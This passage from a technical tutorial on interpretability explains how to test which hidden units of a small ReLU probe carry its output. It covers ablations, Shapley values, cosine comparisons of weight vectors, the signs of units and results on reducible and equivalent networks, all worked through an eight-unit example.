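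### Removing a set or keeping only that set

Removing a set of units tests whether the probe's output depends on them, while keeping only that set and ablating the rest tests whether they are enough to produce the output. Carrying units are defined as a small set that preserves the output by itself, so identifying them requires the second test.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why a component can pass a test of necessity but fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose component C switches on if either A or B is on. When both are on, disabling A has no effect because B keeps C on, and disabling B has no effect because A does. A test of necessity that removes one component at a time therefore misses both. But when both are off, restoring either one switches C on, so a test of sufficiency finds both. If C needs A and B together, the results are reversed, because disabling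 either one switches C off but restoring only one doesn't switch it on.

Language models contain either-or redundancy, meaning that when a researcher disables one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), a backup head may take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Units in a probe's single hidden layer cannot compensate this way because they don't receive one another's activations. They can still be redundant because the output sums their contributions. If several units push the output in the same direction, it may stay on the correct side of zero after one is removed.

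*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding that a set of components is *the* mechanism for a behaviour just because intervening on them changes it. Other components might be able to produce the same behaviour. Whether a component was necessary on a particular input is also a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed. This is hard to settle in a large network, but in a probe the researcher can hold every other activation fixed and calculate the exact output for each input.

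The following table applies both tests to the eight-unit probe. "Output change" is the root-mean-square difference from the original output.

| Units ablated | Accuracy, zero | Output change, zero | Accuracy, mean | Output change, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.1 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 80% | 2.0 | 60% | 1.6 |
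| All except 1, 2 and 3 | 60% | 2.1 | 100% | 0.05 |
| All except 4, 5 and 8 | 60% | 2.8 | 60% | 1.5 |

Keeping units 1, 2 and 3 and setting the others to their means preserves every answer and almost the exact output. Doing the same with units 8, 4 and 5, which have the largest raw mass, makes the output 0.65 on every input, so the probe always answers "positive" and scores 60%. Setting the other units to zero instead gives both sets a score of 60%. The score for units 1, 2 and 3 drops because zeroing unit 8 removes the constant it adds. A researcher using only zero ablation would have to count unit 8 as a fourth carrying unit.

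### Duplicates and cancelling pairs

Units 4 and 5 cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. Removing only unit 4 changes the output because nothing then offsets the amount unit 5 subtracts. Single ablations therefore overstate the importance of each unit in a cancelling pair.

Duplicate units have the opposite effect, which may not show up in accuracy. Zeroing unit 1 raises the output at s = 2 from -1 to 1, which misclassifies both examples there. Zeroing unit 2 as well raises the output to 3, but accuracy stays at 80% because those two examples were already misclassified. The squared change in output does show the effect, since it is 1 for either unit alone and 4 for both together, twice the sum of the separate effects.

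With more duplicates, a test based on accuracy can also fail to detect the group at all. Suppose ten identical units replaced units 1 and 2, each contributing -0.2·ReLU(s). Zeroing one of them would raise the output at s = 2 from -1 to -0.6, and no answer would change. The researcher could zero any two without causing an error, but zeroing a third would raise the output above zero. Tested one at a time, all ten would seem dispensable, yet the probe could not classify the examples at s = 2 correctly without them.

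Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for this kind of redundancy in a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Its first hidden layer had 20 units. Removing one unit reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 44.5 percentage points, and four of the units had little effect. The researchers then removed units in pairs, and some pairs did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the images of the digit 6 only when both units were removed.

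In the same experiments, removing one unit reduced overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points. A single accuracy figure can hide such opposite effects, so it is important to report results for each class when a probe has several.

### A full ablation test

Single ablations give a first impression. A fuller test removes units cumulatively, keeping the earlier ones ablated as each new one goes:

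1. Divide the held-out examples into two parts. Use the first to rank the units and calculate their mean activations.
2. On the second part, ablate the units one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. Then start again with the full probe and ablate from the lowest-ranked upwards.
3. Repeat with many random orderings.
4. After every step, record both the change in output and the accuracy.
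5. Find the smallest set that stays within a tolerance chosen in advance, then remove that set from the full probe to check that the output suffers.

The split in the first step prevents a unit from looking important only because it scored well by chance on the examples used for ranking. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) likewise split 50,000 images into validation and test halves before removing parts of an image classifier.

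*Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) also removes units in descending and ascending order of rank. Removing the highest-ranked units first shows how quickly the probe fails without them, while starting with the lowest-ranked shows how few units are enough, since the units left at each step might be the set that carries the output.

Removing units in random order serves as the control. Morcos and colleagues averaged their curves over ten random orderings and summarised each curve by the area under it. But surviving random removal is weak evidence that a probe's output depends on many units. If only three units in a 256-unit probe carry the output, a random ordering removes about 63 others on average before reaching the first of the three. The gap between the ranked curve and the random ones is therefore the informative comparison.

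Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed why this comparison should use the same probe throughout. They tested two kinds of classifier on neurons selected by various rankings. In some cases, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking, so high accuracy could reflect a good classifier rather than a good ranking.

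For the fourth step, Li and Janson prefer to compare an ablated model's predictions with the original model's predictions rather than with the correct labels. A subset of components can sometimes predict the labels better than the full model by leaving out something the full model uses, but no subset can reproduce the full model's output better than the full model does. It makes sense to report both comparisons, because the labels help in judging whether the changes in output have any practical effect.

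The eight-unit probe shows what a cumulative curve can look like. Ordering the units by the size of their covariance share, smallest first, gives 7, 8, 6, 4, 5, 1, 2, 3. With mean ablation, accuracy after each step is

100%, 100%, 100%, 60%, 100%, 80%, 60%, 60%

The drop at the fourth step comes from removing unit 4 while unit 5 remains. Accuracy recovers at the next step, when only units 1, 2 and 3 are left. A researcher who stopped at the first drop would conclude that the probe needs five units. Completing the curve is therefore important, and a recovery partway along it is a good reason to look for a pair of units that cancel each other.

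The size of the smallest set on the curve is only an upper limit on the number of carrying units, because another ordering might give a smaller set. Antverg and Belinkov note that selecting the best subset of neurons for a probe to read is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Choosing a probe's carrying units is a similar search. A practical improvement is to try removing each unit and each pair of units from the smallest set. Merging duplicates into one unit can shrink the set further but, unlike ablation, changes the probe's weights.

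### Shapley values

Ablation results depend on which other units are present, and a Shapley value deals with this by averaging over many possibilities. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are hidden units and the winnings are a measure of performance, V. Starting with every unit ablated, the researcher restores units in a random order and records how much V changes when unit i returns:

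φᵢ = average over all orderings of [V(S with i) - V(S)]

S is the set of units that came before i in the ordering. The units' values add up to the difference in V between the full probe and one with every unit ablated. A unit that never changes V gets a value of zero, and two units that have the same effect on V in every possible set get equal values.

The eight-unit probe has only 256 possible subsets, which makes an exact calculation easy. With accuracy as V and mean ablation, the results in percentage points are:

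| Unit | Accuracy lost when ablated alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 3.8 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 |

The losses in the middle column add up to 160 points, although the full probe is only 40 points better than one with every unit ablated. The Shapley values add up to exactly 40. They rank units 1, 2 and 3 highest, whereas single ablations rank units 4 and 5 above units 1 and 2. Units 4 and 5 still get a small positive value because each sometimes offsets the damage caused by the other.

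A 256-unit probe has about 10⁷⁷ subsets of units, so researchers sample orderings instead. A thousand orderings require 256,000 measurements, but each only requires adding one unit's stored contributions to a running total. With 1,000 examples, that is 256 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If V is the variance of the output instead of accuracy, no sampling is necessary, because the Shapley value is then the covariance share before division by the total.

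Larger networks require much more computation. Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, with mean ablation. To save time, they skipped measurements when so few filters remained that the network no longer worked, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged among the most important. Each of these steps reduced the work roughly tenfold on a smaller network. Removing the top 10 filters reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

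Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, ran an experiment closer to a probe. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to recognise the ten handwritten digits, and calculated Shapley values by zeroing units. In the main comparison, the hidden layer had 200 units, and they trained ten networks with an L1 penalty (on the absolute size of the weights), ten with an L2 penalty (on their squares) and ten with no penalty.

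In the networks trained with a penalty, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. In the networks trained without a penalty, accuracy was still about 50% after removing the top 40, and removing the other 160 reduced it slightly. A wide hidden layer can therefore depend on a small fraction of its units, but how strongly it does so depends on its training. The cutoff was fixed at 40 units, so these results don't show how few units would be enough.

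Dixit and colleagues also compared each unit's Shapley value with the average size of its weights. The two were almost uncorrelated in networks with up to about 50 units and no penalty. The correlation was higher in wider networks and in those trained with a penalty, especially L1. Weight size may therefore be a reasonable guide to a unit's importance in some over-parameterised probes, but the researcher would need ablations to find out which probes.

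The method required much more computation on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts. Measuring a thousand sampled orderings took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor, because every measurement required running the language model again.

Shapley values can also mislead in wide probes because they divide the credit among duplicates. Each of a hundred identical units gets a small value, so a threshold applied to individual units could discard them all. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't reveal overlapping functions, and suggest measuring interactions between pairs. For a probe, a simple check is to ablate the whole low-ranked group at once.

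### When rankings and ablations disagree

Earlier studies often ranked neurons by how well they distinguished between classes, then found that the ranking poorly predicted the effect of removing them. Most of these studies examined neurons in the network that a probe reads, rather than hidden units inside the probe.

Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity, which is high when the unit responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095 in a digit-recognition network, and it was -0.428 in a network that classified small colour images. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) qualified this result by looking at classes separately. It found that some units were important for recognising particular classes, even though removing a single unit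 made little difference to overall performance.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested groups of units in four image classifiers. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by selectivity for a class and by average activation. Linear probes read the class best from the most selective units, whether they were selective for the class or against it. But removing the group that was both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. Removing units selective against a class did not affect the network's ability to recognise it, even though a probe could use them.

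Antverg and Belinkov found a similar mismatch in multilingual BERT, a language model with 768 neurons in each layer's output. Their best ranking for selecting small sets of neurons from which to read grammatical properties, such as tense, came from a probe that assumed activations follow a bell curve. A simpler ranking, by the difference in each neuron's average activation between categories, was usually better at finding neurons that changed the model's output.

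Their results also show that an ablation can miss neurons that influence the output. In most settings, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2 without changing the model's predictions. For Spanish gender, zeroing 50 neurons from the simpler ranking caused errors on only 1% of words. Shifting the same neurons towards the other gender's averages caused errors on 49%, and in 37% of cases the model kept the right word but gave it the wrong gender. The shifts were as large as eight times the difference between the averages, so they may have pushed some activations outside their normal range. Even so, the low error rate after zeroing does not show that the model ignored these neurons.

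## Comparing the units' input directions and signs

Ablation shows which units a probe's output depends on, but not what they compute together. In the eight-unit probe, units 1, 2 and 3 together compute -2|s|. They can do this because all three read the same axis, one of them in the opposite direction. Finding such relationships in a trained probe requires comparing the units' weight vectors.

### The table of cosines

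The cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is

cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖)

It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, -1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The lengths of the vectors make no difference. This suits ReLU units, since rescaling can change the length of a unit's weight vector without changing what the unit contributes. The cosines for units 1 to 5 are:

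| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring the minus signs leaves two blocks, with units 1 to 3 on the axis u and units 4 and 5 on the axis v. The carrying units matter most here, but including any other unit with a large contribution reveals pairs like 4 and 5. Unit 8 has no direction because its weight vector is zero.

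The cosines in a trained probe are rarely exactly 0, 1 or -1, so the researcher needs a rule for forming groups. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) used hierarchical clustering on the Euclidean distances between weight vectors, which keeps merging the closest vectors or groups until the remaining distances exceed a threshold. For grouping by axis, 1 - |cos| is a better distance because it treats u and -u as the same. If two groups merge whenever any member of one is close to any member of the other, units at angles of 0°, 20° and 40° can end up in one group, although the outer two have a cosine of only 0.77. Requiring every pair in a group to be close prevents this.

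To recover a target network's weights from its outputs, Martinelli and colleagues trained several wider networks to imitate it, pooled and clustered their hidden units, and discarded clusters that were small or poorly aligned. The target's weight vectors recurred across the trained networks, whereas redundant units mostly did not. The recovered layers were less than 10% larger than the originals. A researcher can likewise retrain a probe from several starting points and check which directions recur, but the comparison is less clear-cut because a probe's labels don't come from a network with a definite set of units to recover.

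### How large a cosine chance can produce

Unrelated weight vectors rarely have a cosine of exactly zero. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average cosine is zero and the typical size is 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along a coordinate axis, the cosine is one coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is 0.125 in 64 dimensions, 0.05 in 384, and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral-7B's residual stream.

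The largest cosine in a big table will be well above the typical one. A probe with 256 units has 32,640 pairs. If all the directions were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.5 in 64 dimensions and about 0.2 in 384. A single cosine of 0.4 is therefore unremarkable in 64 dimensions but strong evidence of a relationship in 384. An untrained copy of the probe again gives a useful comparison.

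### Correlated inputs

The ordinary cosine treats all input directions alike, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Two units with quite different weight vectors can therefore respond to the data in almost the same way. A covariance-weighted cosine takes this into account:

cos_Σ(wᵢ, wⱼ) = wᵢᵀΣwⱼ / √(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ · wⱼᵀΣwⱼ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the probe's inputs. The formula gives the correlation between wᵢ·x and wⱼ·x over the dataset, so the researcher can instead record both values for each held-out example and correlate them.

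Either the ordinary or the weighted cosine can be close to 1 while the other is zero. Suppose the input has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1) have an ordinary cosine of zero, but their weighted cosine is 0.98 because both units respond mostly to the first coordinate. The weight vectors (0.1, 1) and (-0.1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their weighted cosine is zero.

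The weighted cosine is better for deciding which units respond to the same thing in a given dataset. The ordinary cosine is still worth reporting, because units that match only under the weighted cosine may behave differently on data with a different covariance.

The chance level also changes, because the outputs of random weight vectors all tend to depend mostly on the few directions in which the inputs vary most. It is roughly 1/√N_eff, where N_eff is the effective number from the contribution ranking, calculated here from each principal component's share of the input variance. If N_eff is 10, the chance level is about 0.32, even when the activations have 384 dimensions.

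Neither cosine considers where the units switch on. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list ReLUs that fire on the same data points as a source of redundancy. If two units are on for exactly the same examples, their total contribution on those examples is

(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)·x + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The researcher could add a small vector to w₁ and compensate by adjusting w₂. As long as no example crosses either unit's boundary, this changes the cosine between w₁ and w₂ but leaves the output the same on all the data. For such units, the combined vector a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ is more informative than the cosine. In the extreme case, the units are on for every example and together act as a linear probe.

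### Two signs for every unit

A hidden unit has two signs that are easy to confuse. The sign of its input direction, u or -u, determines on which side of the boundary it switches on. The sign of its outgoing weight determines whether it then raises or lowers the output. With a bias of zero, there are four kinds of unit:

| Input direction | Outgoing weight | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Positive | ReLU(s) | Raises the output when s is above zero |
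| u | Negative | -ReLU(s) | Lowers the output when s is above zero |
| -u | Positive | ReLU(-s) | Raises the output when s is below zero |
| -u | Negative | -ReLU(-s) | Lowers the output when s is below zero |

A cosine of -1 therefore doesn't mean that two units work against each other. The first and last units in the table have opposite directions, but both make the output increase with s. What a pair computes depends on both signs:

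| Input directions | Outgoing weights | Sum | Role of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same sign | 2·ReLU(s) | Duplicates |
| Same | Opposite signs | 0 | Cancelling pair |
| Opposite | Opposite signs | s | Linear readout |
| Opposite | Same sign | Absolute value of s | Distance readout |

The sums are for outgoing weights of size 1, with the first unit's weight positive. Reversing both outgoing weights reverses the sum.

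Two ReLU units can compute the same function as a linear probe, because ReLU(s) - ReLU(-s) = s. When s is positive, the first term is s and the second is zero. When s is negative, the first term is zero and ReLU(-s) equals -s, so subtracting it gives s.

The distance readout is ReLU(s) + ReLU(-s) = |s|, the distance from the boundary on either side. No linear probe can compute it, because a linear function can't be lower in the middle than at both ends.

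Units 1, 2 and 3 form a distance readout because they cover both directions and all have negative outgoing weights. If unit 3's outgoing weight were 2 instead of -2, the three units would compute -2s. The probe would then misclassify both examples at s = -2 and its accuracy would fall to 80%, even though the table of cosines would be the same.

In a trained probe, the two outgoing weights usually differ in size. Writing q for w·x + b, the general formula is

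a·ReLU(q) + a'·ReLU(-q) = (a + a')·ReLU(q) - a'q

Because ReLU(-q) = ReLU(q) - q, an opposite pair with outgoing weights a and a' is always equivalent to one ReLU unit plus a linear term. If a' = -a, only the linear term remains. If a' = a, the result is a·|q|. With outgoing weights of 3 and -1, the output has a slope of 3 on one side of the boundary and 1 on the other, so the pair combines a linear term with a bend at the boundary.

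### Why the biases matter

These identities require the two units to switch at the same boundary. In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, Stock and Gribonval (2021) call two units twins when the weights and bias of one are the same multiple of the other's. The multiple is positive when the units' input directions match and negative when they are opposite. Units 1 and 2 are positive twins, as are units 4 and 5, while unit 3 is a negative twin of both units 1 and 2.

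Units with the same direction but different biases bend the output at different places. For example, ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1) is zero up to s = 0, rises to 1 at s = 1 and stays there. A third unit can turn this ramp into a bump:

ReLU(s + 1) - 2·ReLU(s) + ReLU(s - 1)

This is zero up to s = -1, rises to 1 at s = 0, falls back to zero at s = 1 and stays there. The three units have pairwise cosines of 1 and outgoing weights of mixed sign, but they don't cancel. To identify a cancelling pair, the researcher has to compare the biases as well, or add up the contributions.

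Stock and Gribonval also give an example in which reversing both units' directions makes no difference to the shape of the output:

ReLU(-s) + ReLU(s - 1) = ReLU(s) + ReLU(1 - s) - 1

Both sides equal zero between s = 0 and s = 1 and increase with distance outside that interval. The units on the left side face outwards, and those on the right side face inwards. You can't tell from the output alone which version a probe contains. The function determines the axis and the positions of the two bends, but it may not determine which way each unit faces. This is another reason to group units by the absolute value of the cosine and consider signs afterwards.

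### One function for each axis

However many units share an axis, they add up to a function of one variable. Suppose k units have weight vectors λᵢu, where each λᵢ is a positive or negative number, and let q = u·x be the position along the axis. Their total contribution is

g(q) = Σᵢ aᵢ·ReLU(λᵢq + bᵢ)

Every term depends on the input only through q, so their sum does too, and a single line plot against q shows it in full. Each term is made of two straight pieces that meet at q = -bᵢ/λᵢ, so the sum is piecewise linear with at most k corners.

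The size of each corner has a simple formula. If λᵢ is positive, the slope of ReLU(λᵢq + bᵢ) changes from 0 to λᵢ as q increases. If λᵢ is negative, the slope changes from λᵢ to 0. Either way it increases by |λᵢ|, so unit i changes the slope of g by

Δᵢ = aᵢ·|λᵢ|

Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, define a unit's kink as its outgoing weight multiplied by the length of its weight vector. They show that kinks at the same boundary add up, and that reversing a unit's direction while keeping its kink changes the output only by a linear function and a constant. The reversal therefore affects the overall slope of g but not where or how sharply g bends.

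In the eight-unit probe, units 1, 2 and 3 all bend the output at s = 0, with kinks of -1, -1 and -2. Together they change the slope by -4, from 2 on the left to -2 on the right. Units 4 and 5 have kinks of 3 and -3, which cancel, so this pair produces no corner.

With several groups, the output is a sum of such functions:

f(x) = c + g₁(u₁·x) + g₂(u₂·x) + ...

The researcher can plot each group's total contribution against position along its axis. Duplicate units then add into a single curve, and a group whose units cancel appears as a flat line. In a trained probe the units align only approximately, so the points scatter around a curve, and the width of the scatter shows how much the single-axis description leaves out. A probe with several outputs has a separate curve for each output, because each output has its own outgoing weights. The same two units can therefore be a linear readout for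 one class and a distance readout for another.

### Odd and even parts

Any function of one variable is the sum of an even part, which takes the same value at q and -q, and an odd part, which takes opposite values there:

g_even(q) = [g(q) + g(-q)] / 2

g_odd(q) = [g(q) - g(-q)] / 2

A single ReLU with no bias has even part |q|/2 and odd part q/2. In a group of units with no biases, the even parts add up to |q|/2 times the sum of aᵢ|λᵢ|, and the odd parts add up to q/2 times the sum of aᵢλᵢ. For units 1, 2 and 3, the first sum is -4 and the second is -1 - 1 + 2 = 0, so the group's output is purely even and equals -2|s|.

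This decomposition helps explain when a linear probe fails. The weights of a linear regression depend on the covariance between each input coordinate and the label. Suppose the label is an even function of q and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. Each example with a positive q then has a mirror image with a negative q and the same label, so their effects on the covariance cancel. The regression gives every coordinate a weight of zero, so it doesn't detect the feature or show which direction it lies along.

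Logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe to classify, has the same problem on the ten examples. Reversing the sign of s leaves the dataset unchanged, so the best weight on s equals its own negative and must be zero. The weight on t is zero for the same reason. The trained probe therefore gives every example a 60% probability of being positive and classifies 60% of them correctly. A linear cut could classify 80% correctly, but logistic regression would not find it.

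If the label depends on both an odd and an even part, a linear probe can find the direction without capturing the whole feature. For example, when the target is ReLU(q) and the inputs are symmetric, linear regression finds the right axis but fits a straight line with slope 1/2. A linear probe can also fail on an odd function, because one that rises near zero and falls farther out can have zero covariance with q.

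The data's symmetry matters as much as the feature's. Suppose s took the values -1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the label were still positive when |s| is at most 1. The positive examples would then be at -1, 0 and 1 and the negative ones at 2 and 3, so a linear probe could separate them perfectly by cutting between 1 and 2. A linear probe's failure on one dataset therefore doesn't show that it would fail on another.

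The Othello probes provide a less obvious example of an even function. Let p be 1 if an occupied tile is "mine" and -1 if it is "yours", and let r be 1 if it is Black's turn and -1 if it is White's. The tile is black when p and r are equal, and white otherwise. This means that

|p + r| - 1

is 1 for a black tile and -1 for a white one. Two units reading the axis p + r in opposite directions are therefore enough to work out the colour. If all four combinations of p and r are equally common, the colour has no covariance with either, and a linear probe that reads only these two features finds nothing. The probes that Li and colleagues trained may have combined the features in another way, but this is the simplest solution with ReLU units.

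### Other activation functions

The reading of an opposite pair depends on the probe's activation function. The following table gives the difference and the sum for several common ones, writing σ for the activation function:

| Activation | σ(s) - σ(-s) | σ(s) + σ(-s) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | s | Absolute value of s |
| GELU | s | Absolute value of s, rounded near zero |
| SiLU | s | s·tanh(s/2) |
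| tanh | 2·tanh(s) | 0 |
| Sigmoid | tanh(s/2) | 1 |

GELU multiplies s by Φ(s), the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. Since Φ(s) and Φ(-s) add up to 1,

GELU(s) - GELU(-s) = s·Φ(s) + s·Φ(-s) = s

The difference is exactly s even though GELU is curved. Martinelli and colleagues explain that this happens whenever an activation function is the sum of a linear function and an even one, as ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus all are. An opposite pair in a GELU probe such as Nadaf's can therefore be a linear readout.

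For tanh, reversing all of a unit's signs gives back the same unit, because -a·tanh(-q) = a·tanh(q). Opposite directions with opposite outgoing weights now make duplicates, and opposite directions with equal outgoing weights cancel. If units 1, 2 and 3 kept their weights but used tanh, they would compute

tanh(s) - 0.5·tanh(2s)

This is an odd function whose absolute value never exceeds 0.5, so it does not resemble -2|s|, which is even. A tanh probe without biases can produce only odd functions plus a constant. It needs biases to detect when s is close to zero, as in tanh(s + 1) - tanh(s - 1), which is highest at s = 0 and falls on both sides.

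*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that the rescaling rule applies to piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. With tanh or GELU, two units can have a cosine of 1 and zero biases and still compute different functions if their weight vectors have different lengths. Both units still depend on the input only through its projection onto the same axis, so their sum is a function of one variable, though it is smooth instead of piecewise linear.

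### Reducible networks

Mathematicians have studied when hidden units are redundant. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. A network is reducible if an equivalent network has fewer hidden units, and irreducible otherwise.

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, Sussmann settled the question in 1992. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result. Such a network is reducible if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

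- a unit has an outgoing weight of zero
- a unit has incoming weights of zero, so its output is constant
- two units have identical incoming weights and biases
- two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases

To remove these conditions, the researcher deletes the first kind of unit, replaces the second kind with a constant added to the output bias, and merges each pair by adding or subtracting the outgoing weights. Farrugia-Roberts proves that repeating these steps, then standardising the signs and sorting the units, turns all equivalent networks into the same final network. That network has the fewest units that can compute the function.

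ReLU networks are harder to reduce because an opposite pair doesn't merge into one unit. It leaves a linear term, and linear terms from different axes can combine. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, give an example with four units:

ReLU(w₁·x) - ReLU(-w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) - ReLU(-w₂·x)

The first pair computes w₁·x and the second computes w₂·x, so the total is (w₁ + w₂)·x. Two units with input directions w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂) can compute the same thing. The cosine table for the original four units would show two axes, although the output depends on only one direction, which is different from both. A researcher should therefore add up the linear terms from all groups before counting directions.

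Dereich and Kassing showed that if the output bends along n distinct boundaries, with n at least 1, the smallest equivalent network has n, n + 1 or n + 2 units. It needs at least one unit for each boundary. Each of these units can face either way, and each choice of directions leaves a different linear term over. If some choice leaves no linear term, n units are enough. If the remaining term lies along the input axis of one of the units, one more unit can supply it by forming an opposite pair with that unit. Otherwise, two extra units can always supply it as a linear readout. A function of a single axis never needs more than n + 1 units.

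This gives an exact answer for the eight-unit probe. Its output bends at s = 0, at t = 0 because of unit 6, and at s = 5 because of unit 7. No choice of directions removes the linear term in s, but that term lies along u, so the smallest equivalent network has four units. Two compute -2|s|, and the other two reproduce units 6 and 7. Exact equivalence requires keeping unit 7 even though no example in the dataset switches it on. Removing units 6 and 7 changes the output on these ten examples by at most 0.1, and merging units 1 and 2 then leaves only two units.

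*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) shows that every equivalence between these networks comes from reordering, rescaling, merging or removing units, or from the identity ReLU(s) - ReLU(-s) = s, so there are no other kinds of redundancy to look for. After all possible merging, a hidden layer computes a linear function only if its units form opposite pairs whose kinks cancel.

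The identity can still produce surprising equivalences. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, three units have outgoing weights of 1 and incoming weight vectors (1, 1), (-1, 0) and (0, -1), no two of which share an axis. Because these vectors add up to zero, reversing the incoming weights and biases of all three units changes the output only by a constant, which the output bias can absorb. If the probe had a fourth unit that stayed the same, its nonzero cosines with these three would all change sign.

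### What exact equivalence leaves open

Redundant units can point in any direction. In the eight-unit probe, units 4 and 5 would still cancel if they turned together from v to any other direction. Farrugia-Roberts proves more generally that any reducible tanh network can change gradually into any equivalent network of the same width without its output changing along the way. If at least half of its units are redundant, a path of seven straight segments through weight space is enough. A group of aligned units is therefore meaningful only if their contributions do not sum to zero.

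A finite dataset can't establish exact equivalence between ReLU networks in general. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with the three-unit bump. For any finite set of inputs, one network can have a bump narrow enough to fit in a gap between them, and a second network can have a bump somewhere else that also avoids them. Both networks output zero on every input in the set but compute different functions.

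Xia and Xu show that if a ReLU network with m units and d input dimensions is known, and each unit has its own boundary, a set of (2m + 2)·m·d inputs chosen for that network can distinguish it from every other irreducible network with m units. For three units and 4,096 input dimensions, this takes 98,304 inputs. For tanh and sigmoid networks, a single set can distinguish all irreducible networks of a given width from one another, but their construction requires about 17 million inputs for the same width and input dimension.

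Approximate equality on realistic inputs is usually enough for interpreting a probe. Bushnaq and colleagues measure it with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between two networks' outputs over a dataset. This loss is the square of the output change in the ablation tests. They suggest choosing the tolerance to fit the question, for instance by using the variation between networks trained from different starting points. A researcher could then merge two units in a probe if merging them changes the output less than retraining from a different starting point would.

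It is important to measure this change in output even when the cosines look conclusive, because large outgoing weights can magnify tiny differences. Suppose one unit has weight vector u, the other has u + 0.01v, and their outgoing weights are 100 and -100:

100·ReLU(s) - 100·ReLU(s + 0.01t)

The pair's output varies along the direction v, which is almost perpendicular to both weight vectors. When s = 1 and t is 1 or -1, the first term is 100, the second is 100 + t, and the difference is -t. The units could be mistaken for a cancelling pair on the axis u because the cosine between their weight vectors is 0.99995 and their outgoing weights are equal and opposite.

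## Counting the directions and rebuilding a smaller probe

Grouping units by cosine similarity gives a clear answer when a few tight groups contain every unit that matters. In trained probes, though, some weight vectors often lie between the groups. Three groups can also lie in one plane, in which case the probe uses only two independent directions. To count the independent directions, a researcher can analyse the weights or the gradients, train a new probe that must first project its input onto a few directions, or fit a quadratic function. These methods can give very different counts for the same probe.

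### From eigenvalues to a count

The analyses of weights and gradients both produce a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular input directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ... measure how much each direction matters. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues gives the matrix's rank, but in a trained probe noise makes almost all of them nonzero. Two other formulas give less weight to small eigenvalues:

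participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

stable rank = Σᵢ λᵢ / λ₁

The participation ratio applies the formula for the effective number of units to the eigenvalues' shares of their total. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the stable rank both equal k. Otherwise the stable rank is lower than the participation ratio, which is lower than the rank. With one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, for example, the stable rank is 2, the participation ratio is about 4 and the rank is 101. The largest eigenvalues are also worth reporting, because a direction with a small share can still determine some of the probe's answers.

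### Singular values of the weight matrix

The quickest method uses only the weights. If the rows of a matrix W are the units' weight vectors, the squares of its singular values are the eigenvalues of

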